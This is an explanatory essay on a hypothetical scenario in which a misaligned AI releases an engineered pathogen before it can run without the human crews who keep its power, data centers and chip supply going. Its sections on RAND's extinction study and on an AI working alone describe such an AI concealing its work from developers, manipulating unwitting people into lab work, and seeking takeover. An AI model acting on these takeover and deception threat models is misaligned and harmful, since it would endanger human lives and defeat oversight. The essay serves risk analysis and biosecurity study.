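# An AI-designed pandemic that kills the workforce maintaining the AI's own compute

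## What is the scenario, and what does an AI need to keep running?

The scenario is a hypothetical catastrophe in which a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) releases an engineered pathogen while it still depends on people to run power stations, data centers and chip factories. Many of those people die or stop coming to work. The equipment they maintained begins to fail, some of it quickly and some over years, and the AI starts to lose its compute, meaning the chips it runs on and the machines built around them. Whether it would lose all of its compute, and how soon, is debatable.

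The scenario can only happen during a gap period, when an AI could cause such a pandemic but could not yet do without human workers. The pandemic begins before robots can replace those workers, whereas in other stories of AI takeover the robots tend to come first. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the AI takes over a country, builds robots, and then releases biological weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a scenario in which, as *Extinction Attacks* summarizes it, a biological weapon kills "almost everyone" and drones deal with the survivors, so there too the machines are ready before the attack.

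The question goes back to 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied in a post titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) that if this happened to something like present society, the AI would probably doom itself too. A reader objected that anything able to kill everyone in an instant must already have made itself independent of humanity. That may well be true of the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, but it is much less clear for an AI that kills with a disease, because causing a pandemic might take far less ability than running a chip industry.

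### How many people die

The scenario comes in three versions, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

In the extinction version of the scenario, everyone dies, so any system still running has to run without human operators. This version is also the hardest to defend epidemiologically. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs its own argument, separate from any argument for a terrible disaster, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

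In the mass-death version, most people die but many survive, including some who know how to run a power station. They would want electricity for themselves, and it is hard to see why they would send any to the AI if they had found out that it had designed the pandemic.

The lost-crews version needs far fewer deaths. Society survives, but the people who run power and computing are dead, ill or at home. These can be small groups who share a room. During COVID-19 one American power producer isolated all its control room operators, outside operators and instrument technicians without waiting for a first confirmed case because, as Electricity Forum reported, those staffs were too small to lose anyone. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability across the continent, recorded in its *Pandemic Response* (2021) that some operators switched between their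 main and backup control centers to keep crews apart. NERC's *Workforce, Supply Chain Disruptions Key Elements in Ongoing Pandemic Preparations* (2020) reported no specific threat to grid operations, or degradation of them, that spring, and the precautions may have helped. But the great majority of people infected with COVID-19 survived, so this is weak evidence about a much deadlier disease.

Three terms from epidemiology and workforce planning make the versions easier to compare. The attack rate is the share of a population that becomes infected during an epidemic. The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. Absenteeism is the share of living workers who are not at work, because they are ill, caring for others or afraid. Write *a* for the attack rate, *f* for the infection fatality ratio and *h* for absenteeism. If workers catch the disease and die of it at the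 same rate as everyone else, then

share of the population that dies = *a* × *f*

share of the workforce still at work = (1 − *a* × *f*) × (1 − *h*)

In an invented example with an attack rate of 60%, a fatality ratio of 50% and absenteeism of 40% among survivors, the disease kills 30% of people and leaves 42% of the old workforce at work. If the fatality ratio is 1% instead, deaths fall to 0.6%, yet only about 60% of the workforce turns up. Fear and illness can therefore empty a lot of posts without many deaths, which is why the lost-crews version is worth taking seriously. But absent workers can come back with their skills, which are lost when workers die.

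The first formula also shows that disease alone would kill everyone, as the extinction version requires, only if the attack rate and the fatality ratio were both 100%. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million alive.

### From the running model to the mine

A model is a very large file of numbers, and it does nothing until chips load those numbers into memory and calculate with them. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar accelerators, and a big model needs many at once. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper on keeping models in service when hardware breaks, reports that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, required at least 320 GPUs for one stage of its service. The chips work so closely together that one failure can halt the whole system.

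The chips sit in a data center. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists the other equipment there: storage, switches and routers, cooling equipment, batteries, backup generators, and lighting and office equipment for the staff on site. Servers take around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center. Cooling takes from about 7% at the most efficient giant sites to over 30% at less efficient company sites. Cooling matters more than those shares suggest, because nearly all the power a server uses becomes heat. By 2027, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. If a cooling pump stops, a hall full of such racks can have to shut down even when it has plenty of electricity.

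A data center also depends on the network and the grid outside its fence. Cables carry data between the site and the rest of the world, and people climb poles and crawl through ducts to mend them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes single sites drawing tens to hundreds of megawatts. That power ordinarily comes from the grid, with batteries and generators for outages. The grid relies on transformers, lines, control rooms and power plants, all of which need operators and repair crews. Many plants burn fuel, so they also depend on gas fields, mines, pipelines and trucks, which need crews of their own. All of this equipment wears out, and spare parts are not easy to get even now, with everyone at work. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and computer components tightened over the year.

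The chips have a longer supply chain, with fewer suppliers at each stage. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes these stages. The Dutch firm ASML has a unique position in the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to making and packaging advanced chips in its factories, called fabs. A few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory, and Nvidia designs the leading accelerators. None of these can substitute for another. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which workers pass on through practice and nobody has written down.

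The chain of things an AI needs to keep running may extend through the whole economy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee gives the example of a factory that needs material from a mine in Chile, which means somebody has to be at the mine to do the work that machines can't. Cotra would like to see a detailed map of how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain existing AI systems.

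A single surviving AI would need far less than the whole AI industry does, though. The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. A few hundred chips need a tiny fraction of that. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the more general point that AI would depend less on physical infrastructure if capable systems came to need fewer resources. How far that dependence could shrink matters a great deal to the scenario, since an AI that could run on a rack and some solar panels would depend on far fewer people.

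### Running, repairing and replacing

An AI may need the chain for three different purposes: to keep running now, to repair what breaks, and to make more hardware.

The AI's first need is to keep running, and this is also the need that fails fastest. Servers need constant electricity and cooling, and once the backup batteries and generators run out, even undamaged chips stop. The file of numbers that makes up the AI stays on disk, so a person or a robot could restart it if the power returned. Until then, the AI on those chips can't do anything to help restore the power or restart itself.

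Repair is a slower problem. Hardware fails often, even in well-staffed data centers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 older H100 chips. That works out to one failure per chip about every four and a half years in the small cluster and about every six years in the large one.

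Many of these failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) separates faults after which a job can resume on the same hardware from "fatal" ones, which require a reset, a repair or a replacement. A restart was enough to fix 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

Software can also work around hardware that stays broken. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them due to hardware. Automatic systems found and removed many of the faulty servers. They did badly with numerical errors, where a calculation goes wrong and the machine may report no fault. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, in searches that took from several hours to several days. A capable AI might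 do that diagnosis itself, but replacing the part takes physical work, sometimes by people from outside the data center. On a platform with roughly 2,000 accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), the main cause of repair delays was the schedule of the outside firms that serviced them.

Huawei's system doesn't wait for a repair. It leaves out the dead chip and resumes service in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 could lose one thirty-second of its "experts", the specialized parts of the network that it uses as needed, with very little loss of accuracy. An unstaffed data center could therefore keep running on fewer chips as some fail. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that put hardware failures at 2–5% of nodes (roughly, servers) a month. At that rate, if none were repaired or replaced, between 54% and 78% of the servers would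 still be working after a year.

That calculation overstates the losses in one way, since a restart or reset would revive some of the servers. The bigger problem is probably that it assumes the power, cooling and network keep working. The Huawei method also covers only single failed chips, not the loss of several servers at once or a network that splits in two, so the losses could be worse than calculated.

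Replacement hardware is the need an AI could leave unmet the longest. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. If so, an AI that kept its power on could lose every fab in the world and not run short of chips for some time. If the electricity fails in the first weeks, it doesn't matter whether the fabs survive. But if the AI can keep some power and some spare parts, it may have years to learn how to make the rest of what it needs.

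### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that could meet all three needs without people would be past the gap period. The standard definition of that state comes from Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026). AI systems are self-sufficient if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The test covers the software, the chips it runs on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

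Self-sufficiency therefore depends on the state of the world at the time as well as on the AI's ability. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots, in a world where people have kept that job for themselves. If everyone died, the AI might not manage to build and place the robots in time to save the grid it runs on, though she allows that it might find some creative way out. The programmer Vitalik Buterin had earlier proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence, in which, as Coinlive reported, the AI gets a robot body once the humans have gone and has to carry on civilization from there. An AI could pass Buterin's test, which mostly measures ability, but fail Cotra's because it had too few robots in the right places, and in this scenario that shortage would shut it down.

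Cotra expects that once AI can do every part of its own production, companies will hand the work over within a couple of years or so, because it would be faster and cheaper. If she is right, slow deployment would add little to the gap period, though the wait for AI to become able to do the work could still be long.

Cotra's test is also stricter than survival. It requires indefinite growth, but an AI that only needed to last ten years on leftover equipment while it worked out how to build more could fail the test on the day of the pandemic and still survive. It may also be hard to tell when AI passes the test, because Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and people fill the gaps, with no one sure how replaceable those people are.

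## Could an AI cause a pandemic this deadly?

The most detailed public study of this question looked at the hardest case, a pandemic that kills everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the American think tank RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

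Vermeer explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilization that left survivors.

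Even the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave people alive, but the team couldn't rule out extinction from a pandemic. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as "not able to determine" whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk. Vermeer goes further in his article, writing that engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. He gives no evidence for this there, so the team's more cautious verdict is probably the better guide.

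Even a pathogen with 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A pandemic would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion.

Those figures also assume that everyone catches the disease. If a tenth of humanity avoided infection, about 800 million people would survive however lethal the pathogen was. This is why isolation matters so much in RAND's analysis. Some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them after society began to collapse. By then, the RAND team wrote, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". That shutdown, which RAND treats as an obstacle to extinction, is what happens to the AI in the gap-period scenario.

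RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to wipe out humanity:

- It would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. An AI in the gap period lacks the fourth by definition. So if RAND is right, an AI that released a pathogen during that period would most likely fail to cause extinction, but it could kill billions of people and lose its own compute.

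### The objection that control needs fewer deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its nine million people, or about 0.01%. The Observatory also saw no reason why a very capable AI would limit itself to the three dangers RAND studied.

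A commenter replied that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. Both points seem partly right. RAND answered a narrower question than whether AI is an existential threat, and its answer can't settle the wider one.

The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, though, because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, and the 0.01% figure counts only the victims of one air raid. Germany also gained a country with living workers and working power stations, and an AI that took control through threats would likewise keep the crews that maintain its computers. If the Observatory is right that control takes few deaths, AI takeover is more plausible in general. But this scenario is somewhat less plausible, because an AI that wanted control would have less reason to start a pandemic that killed much of its workforce.

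The Observatory also complained that RAND expected an AI to need capable robots, when it could steal money and hire people. This may be partly a misreading, because according to The Sociable's summary, RAND allowed for either robots or human help, and persuading people is one of RAND's four capabilities. Hiring people does make the start of the scenario easier to imagine, since the AI wouldn't have to wait for robots before acting. It would help the AI much less afterwards, because many of the people it might want to hire would be dead or in hiding, and its money might not buy anything.

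### How much less than extinction would be enough

Neither the mass-death version of the scenario nor the lost-crews version needs a pandemic anywhere near as lethal as the one RAND studied.

However, even a catastrophic pandemic might not be deadly enough to wipe out the workforce. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (O'Prey and Teran) describes an exercise that the nonprofit NTI ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic in which an extremist group used AI to help engineer a pathogen. The pandemic caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, which is about 7% of cases and about 0.75% of the world's population. At that death rate, more than 99% of workers would survive, so any staff shortage would come almost entirely from illness and fear.

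The range between that exercise and RAND's pathogen is very wide. A disease that killed 30% of people, as in the earlier invented example, would kill 2.4 billion, which is still far short of extinction.

A deadlier disease would frighten more people into staying at home, which would lower the attack rate and save lives. But operators who stay at home are not at work, so the isolation that makes extinction so hard could help bring about the lost-crews version.

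The AI wouldn't have to want everyone dead, either. RAND's team thought extinction was implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it, but an AI could cause this scenario by releasing a pathogen for a more limited purpose and misjudging how far it would spread. The evidence on whether AI could produce such a pathogen is mixed.

### What AI adds in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest randomized trial so far of whether language models help beginners with complex work in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without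 the usual safety filters. All participants had to work out the procedures without instruction.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models seem to have given some help, though probably not a lot. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, they calculated, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. But people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

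Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have helped so little because people learn practical skills better from a demonstration than from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If a lack of tacit knowledge were the only barrier, the result would be fairly reassuring, because a better chatbot doesn't give anyone practical skill. But better models can remove the barrier of bad advice. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable result for 2026 models seems to be public.

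The work in the trial was also easier than a real project would be, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, an AI looking for helpers would have no reason to choose beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Whatever those scientists intended, the case suggests that a trial of novices covers only part of the risk.

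AI has made clearer progress in biological design, which happens on a computer. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies concluded that no AI tool then available could design a new virus from scratch, and that physical production remained a bottleneck. But in August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that generative AI had helped compose a complete working genome for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. The host of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called such work a "powerful warning sign", but noted that these viruses don't infect people. Killing bacteria in a laboratory is a long way from causing a pandemic that kills a large share of those infected, and nobody has publicly shown that an AI can design a pathogen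 capable of that.

### The thresholds that developers use

AI companies test their models for dangerous biological ability before release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for weapons that are not novel and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-2 is more relevant to a pandemic worse than any in history. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied protections for both. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

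In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the successor, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic's judgment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. gentic.news argues that when a dangerous ability is hard to measure, companies will tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. That is plausible, since it takes positive evidence to show that it has.

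The definition of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, compares the old and new versions. CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model reaches it if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears to be higher, so "not reached" may be less reassuring than it would have been under the old definition.

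CB-2 still concerns a model that helps a team. A model that crossed the threshold could replace the team's best scientists, but people would still provide the laboratory, money and labor, and decide to go ahead.

The safeguards have the same focus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model, of which Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards can stop a user from getting dangerous help, but they may do much less if the model itself is misaligned and somebody is running it without them.

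OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is more relevant to the second of RAND's four capabilities, control over physical systems, than to biology, because access to a laboratory's computers doesn't give an AI people to do the lab work.

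### Helping a person and acting alone

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained the materials, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent, or released a pathogen. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges this but argues that the risk still deserves attention because AI agents could lower the practical barriers to acting on a wish to do harm.

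When an AI helps a person, the person chooses the goal, checks the advice against laboratory results and does the physical work. An AI acting alone would have to form the goal itself, pursue it through a long project with many failed experiments without its developers noticing, and find some way to act in the physical world.

According to The Sociable, RAND's team lists the stages of such a project as acquiring, designing, processing, weaponizing and deploying a pathogen. Only design can be done entirely on a computer. The other stages require people to handle physical material and to run and repair equipment. Machines do some of this work in modern laboratories, but people still stock and service them. Anyone involved might become suspicious. Suppliers can also be an obstacle, and Homeland Security Newswire's list includes a report of new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

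*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by the firm Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. Because the simulation leaves out the physical work, a perfect score would show that the model can plan experiments and interpret the results, which is a large part of what a scientist does, but not that it could run a laboratory with no people in it.

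AI does seem to be taking over the scientific part. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic wrote at the time that AI models have "increasingly autonomous research capabilities" and warned that these could enable dangerous research if safety measures were weak.

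For now, the most plausible version of the scenario is probably one in which an AI does the science and people do the physical work without knowing what it is for. The closest evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which only about one in twenty of the people with AI help completed the core sequence. Trained staff and better models would presumably do better, but nobody knows by how much.

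An AI would need people's help to create a pathogen only until that project ended, but it would need crews at power stations and data centers in many places for as long as it ran. It might therefore find enough help to cause a pandemic years before it could replace the people who maintain its computers.

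## How many missing workers would stop essential services?

An AI that released a pathogen during the gap period would lose workers to death, illness and fear at the same time. The staffing formula, (1 − *a* × *f*) × (1 − *h*), gives the share of the original workforce still at work, where *a* is the attack rate, *f* is the infection fatality ratio and *h* is the share of survivors who are absent. If a hypothetical disease infected 60% of people and killed half of those infected, and 40% of the survivors were absent, 42% of the original workforce would still be at work.

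The missing 58% of the workforce is made up of the 30% who died and the 28% who are alive but not at work. Better pay, safer workplaces or the end of the outbreak could bring back the second group. But even if all of them returned, staffing would reach only 70% until somebody trained replacements for the dead.

Some employers could manage for a long time with 42% of their staff by doing only urgent work. Employers that rely on small crews of specialists are much less able to do that.

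### Why small crews fail first

Take a control room with a crew of ten, six of whom have to be there for it to run. If each member is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least six turn up is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 10, of

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of ten. With *p* at 0.8 the crew has enough people about 97% of the time. With *p* at 0.42 it has enough about 20% of the time.

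A power grid needs many crews at once. If it needs five crews like this one, the chance that all five have enough workers is about 85% in the first case (0.97 to the fifth power) and 0.03%, or about one in 3,000, in the other.

| Share of staff available | One crew of ten has its six | Five separate crews all have six | Fifty people in one pool fill thirty posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 85% | over 99% |
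| 70% | 85% | 44% | 95% |
| 60% | 63% | 10% | 56% |
| 42% | 20% | 0.03% | under 1% |

At 60% availability, the average crew has exactly the six people it needs, but any one crew falls short more than a third of the time, and there is only a 10% chance that all five crews have enough people. Illness and fear alone could bring staffing down to 60%, even if very few people died.

Large workforces are less likely to fall short of the staff they need. At 70% availability, a crew of ten that needed six workers would fall short 15% of the time, while an organization with 1,000 interchangeable workers that needed 600 would practically never fall short.

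These numbers are all illustrative, and their weakest part is probably the assumption that workers' absences are independent. People who share a control room infect each other, so a crew tends to be nearly all well or nearly all sick. In the extreme case, where either the whole crew turns up or nobody does, the chance of having enough people is *p*. When availability is 80%, that chance is 80% instead of the table's 97%, and when availability is 42%, it is 42% instead of 20%. Infection within crews therefore makes a mild pandemic more dangerous to a control room than the table shows, but in a severe one it might leave a few crews intact by luck.

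Sites can also lend each other staff. The last column of the table treats the fifty people as a single pool in which anyone can fill any post. Pooling greatly raises the chance of filling all thirty posts at 70% availability, but makes little difference at 42%, when only 21 people are at work on average. However, 21 people could still run three of the five control rooms if they could get there and knew the equipment.

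Grid operators are hard to replace because they have to know the equipment. Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live in Isolation* reports that they need months of training on software that shows them tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds. Many come to the job with experience in air traffic control or running reactors on nuclear submarines.

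If the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's power grid, had no operators available, the utilities Con Edison and National Grid would take over its reliability work. A Con Edison spokesman told E&E News that the companies hold drills for this. The arrangement should work well if one control room burns down or has an outbreak, but a pandemic that emptied NYISO's control rooms would probably leave the utilities short of operators too.

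### The operators who lived at work

NYISO, New York's grid operator, had a pandemic plan for more than 20 years before it needed one, according to its *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). In March 2020 it asked for volunteers to live at its two control centers. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) recounts this through two of the operators.

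Thirty-seven people volunteered: 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. They tested negative for the virus, moved into trailers on March 23 and stayed for eight weeks. The group at the main center worked nights and the group at the backup center worked days, so an outbreak at one site would not have reached the other group.

The grid held up, as NERC found it did across the continent that spring. With so many people at home, the New York operators also had to manage the lowest daytime demand they had ever seen. Voltage can rise too far when demand is low and power plants stay online, so they had to keep it within safe limits.

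This is good evidence that a small crew can protect itself for two months, but the crew had a lot of help. A hospital tested the volunteers four days after the decision to isolate them, and in a faster pandemic there might be no test that early. Catering staff supplied their food, although fresh supplies took a few days to arrive. The operators also needed power plant staff and line crews outside the gates to keep the grid working.

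The volunteers also left their families behind, which one of them called the hard part. If the disease had killed half of the people it infected, they might have refused, or they might have seen a sealed site as the safest place to be, especially if their families could come too.

### How many people stayed away in past epidemics

Official planning for influenza assumes far less disruption than the 42% example. FluWorkLoss, a planning tool from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), includes attack rates of 15%, 25% and 35%. *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia* (Orsi and Santos, 2009) used these rates in its simulations.

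The share of workers out sick on a given day is lower than the attack rate, because people fall ill at different times. If 35% of workers got sick over four weeks and each missed one week, about 9% would be out sick on an average day. But attack rates don't count workers who stay home to look after children or because they are afraid.

Measured absences have often been small. The review *Socioeconomic impacts of airborne and droplet-borne infectious diseases on industries* includes an analysis of insurance claims from 1.4 million Chilean workers during the 2009 influenza pandemic. In the two peak months, days missed because of flu rose by 800%, an increase of 0.042 days per person per month, or one extra day off each month for every 24 workers. Chile lost at least 0.2% of its labor supply.

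The same review covers a Singapore hospital with 4,261 staff, where sick leave for fever ran at 1.4 per 1,000 staff-days during the 2003 SARS epidemic. SARS killed a far larger share of the people it infected than the 2009 influenza did, so this low rate is somewhat encouraging. But it counts only staff with a fever, so it would miss anyone who stayed away out of fear.

Precautions can also keep more people at home than the disease does. In a survey of 151 American physicians during COVID-19, also in the review, 1% had caught the virus and another 8% had quarantined because of a suspected infection. If one worker in a control room coughed, sending home everyone who might have been exposed could remove most of the shift, but keeping them at work could lose the whole shift to the disease a week later.

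Researchers have also asked people whether they would come to work in a pandemic, but the answers don't give a usable value for *h*. In *Healthcare workers' willingness to work during an influenza pandemic*, Aoyagi, Beck and colleagues (2015) tried to combine 43 studies into a single estimate but gave up because the results differed too much. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies comes from real differences rather than chance, was 99.2%.

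These surveys are also limited by who answers them. *Alberta family physicians’ willingness to work during an influenza pandemic* (Dickinson, Bani-Adam and colleagues, 2013) used a random sample of 1,000 doctors, of whom 192 took part. Doctors who fill in a questionnaire about pandemic work may be more willing to do it than those who don't. Hospital and clinic staff, who chose jobs that involve sick people, may also be a poor guide to how power station staff would behave. *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees’ willingness to report to work* (von Gottberg, Krumm and colleagues, 2016) surveyed a more relevant group, 1,566 employees of a large German city. But its questions were also about influenza, and what people expect to do in an imagined pandemic may differ from what they do in a real one.

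The 1918 influenza, the obvious historical comparison, killed around 50 million people by common estimates, or roughly 3% of the world's population. It is evidence that a society can live through a severe pandemic. But economies then relied much less on electricity and not at all on computers, so it gives little indication of whether a modern grid could run without half of its operators.

### When industries depend on each other

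A company can have all of its own staff at work and still stop because a supplier has stopped. Economists study such effects with input–output models, which go back to the work of Wassily Leontief in the 1930s. The basic model is

**x** = **Ax** + **c**

where **x** lists the output of every industry, **c** lists what final customers buy, and **A** is a table of how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its own product.

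Orsi and Santos use a version that tracks "inoperability", the share of an industry's normal output that it has lost:

**q** = **A\*q** + **c\***

Here **q** lists each industry's total loss, **c\*** lists the losses that begin in the industry itself, and **A\*** describes how strongly the industries depend on each other. Suppose a pandemic directly cuts two industries' output by 10% each, and the first depends on the second with a coefficient of 0.5. The first industry's total loss is then 10% plus half of 10%, or 15%.

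The losses also take time to spread and to heal, so Orsi and Santos calculate them day by day:

**q**(*t* + 1) = **q**(*t*) + **K**[**A\*q**(*t*) + **c\***(*t*) − **q**(*t*)]

In the model, the matrix **K** sets how quickly each industry adjusts. The model simulated a four-week influenza pandemic in Virginia 10,000 times at each of the CDC's three attack rates. The loss in the worst-hit industry peaked at about 14%, 24% and 34%, close to the attack rate each time.

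The cost to the whole state was much smaller. The expected loss was $4.6 billion, or 1.3% of the state's gross domestic product (GDP), at an attack rate of 15%, and $7.7 billion, or 2.2%, at 25%. Orsi and Santos give slightly different percentages in their discussion section, 1.2% and 2.0%, with 2.8% for the worst case. These results are close to a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about 2.25%, but Orsi and Santos acknowledge that they are hard to verify because historical data is so scarce. In the mildest case, it took 63 days after the pandemic ended for every industry to almost fully recover.

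*Risk‐Based Input‐Output Analysis of Influenza Epidemic Consequences on Interdependent Workforce Sectors* (Santos, May and El Haimar, 2013) uses the same approach for the region around Washington, DC, with data from the 2009 influenza pandemic. The most critical industries by money lost were mostly those that contribute most to the region's economy, such as federal government enterprises, while the most critical by share of output lost were mostly those that deal with the epidemic itself, such as hospitals. *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* applies the same kind of model to a bigger shock and counts deaths and stay-at-home orders as well as illness.

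Scaling these results up to a pandemic that killed a third of the workforce would be a mistake. In the Virginia simulations, recovery starts sharply on day 28 because everybody goes back to work that day, which could not happen if a large share of the workers had died.

Losses in the models are also proportional, so an industry with 20% fewer workers loses output roughly in line with how much it relies on labor. But a control room that normally has ten operators may still do its whole job with seven and be unable to do any of it with five.

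Because the coefficients come from what industries buy from each other, the model can underestimate how much damage a few missing crews would do. Electricity, for example, is a small part of most companies' spending, but nearly all of them stop without it.

### From mild pandemics to deadly ones

None of this evidence comes from a disease that killed a large share of the people who run modern infrastructure. COVID-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2022, or about 0.25% of humanity, according to *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023). The evidence therefore covers cases where *a* × *f* in the formula is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on *h*.

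Some of this should still apply to a deadlier disease. Small crews would be fragile for the same reasons, and splitting them up and housing them on site would still make sense. Absences would probably be higher than in 2009 or 2020 because people would have more to fear, but we can only guess how much higher.

The usual remedies for staff shortages would also be less effective. During COVID-19, employers could often wait a couple of weeks for workers to recover, or borrow staff from less affected areas. In a pandemic that hit every region hard, many absent workers would never return, and neighboring utilities would need their own staff. New operators would need months of training from colleagues who were already covering for workers who had died.

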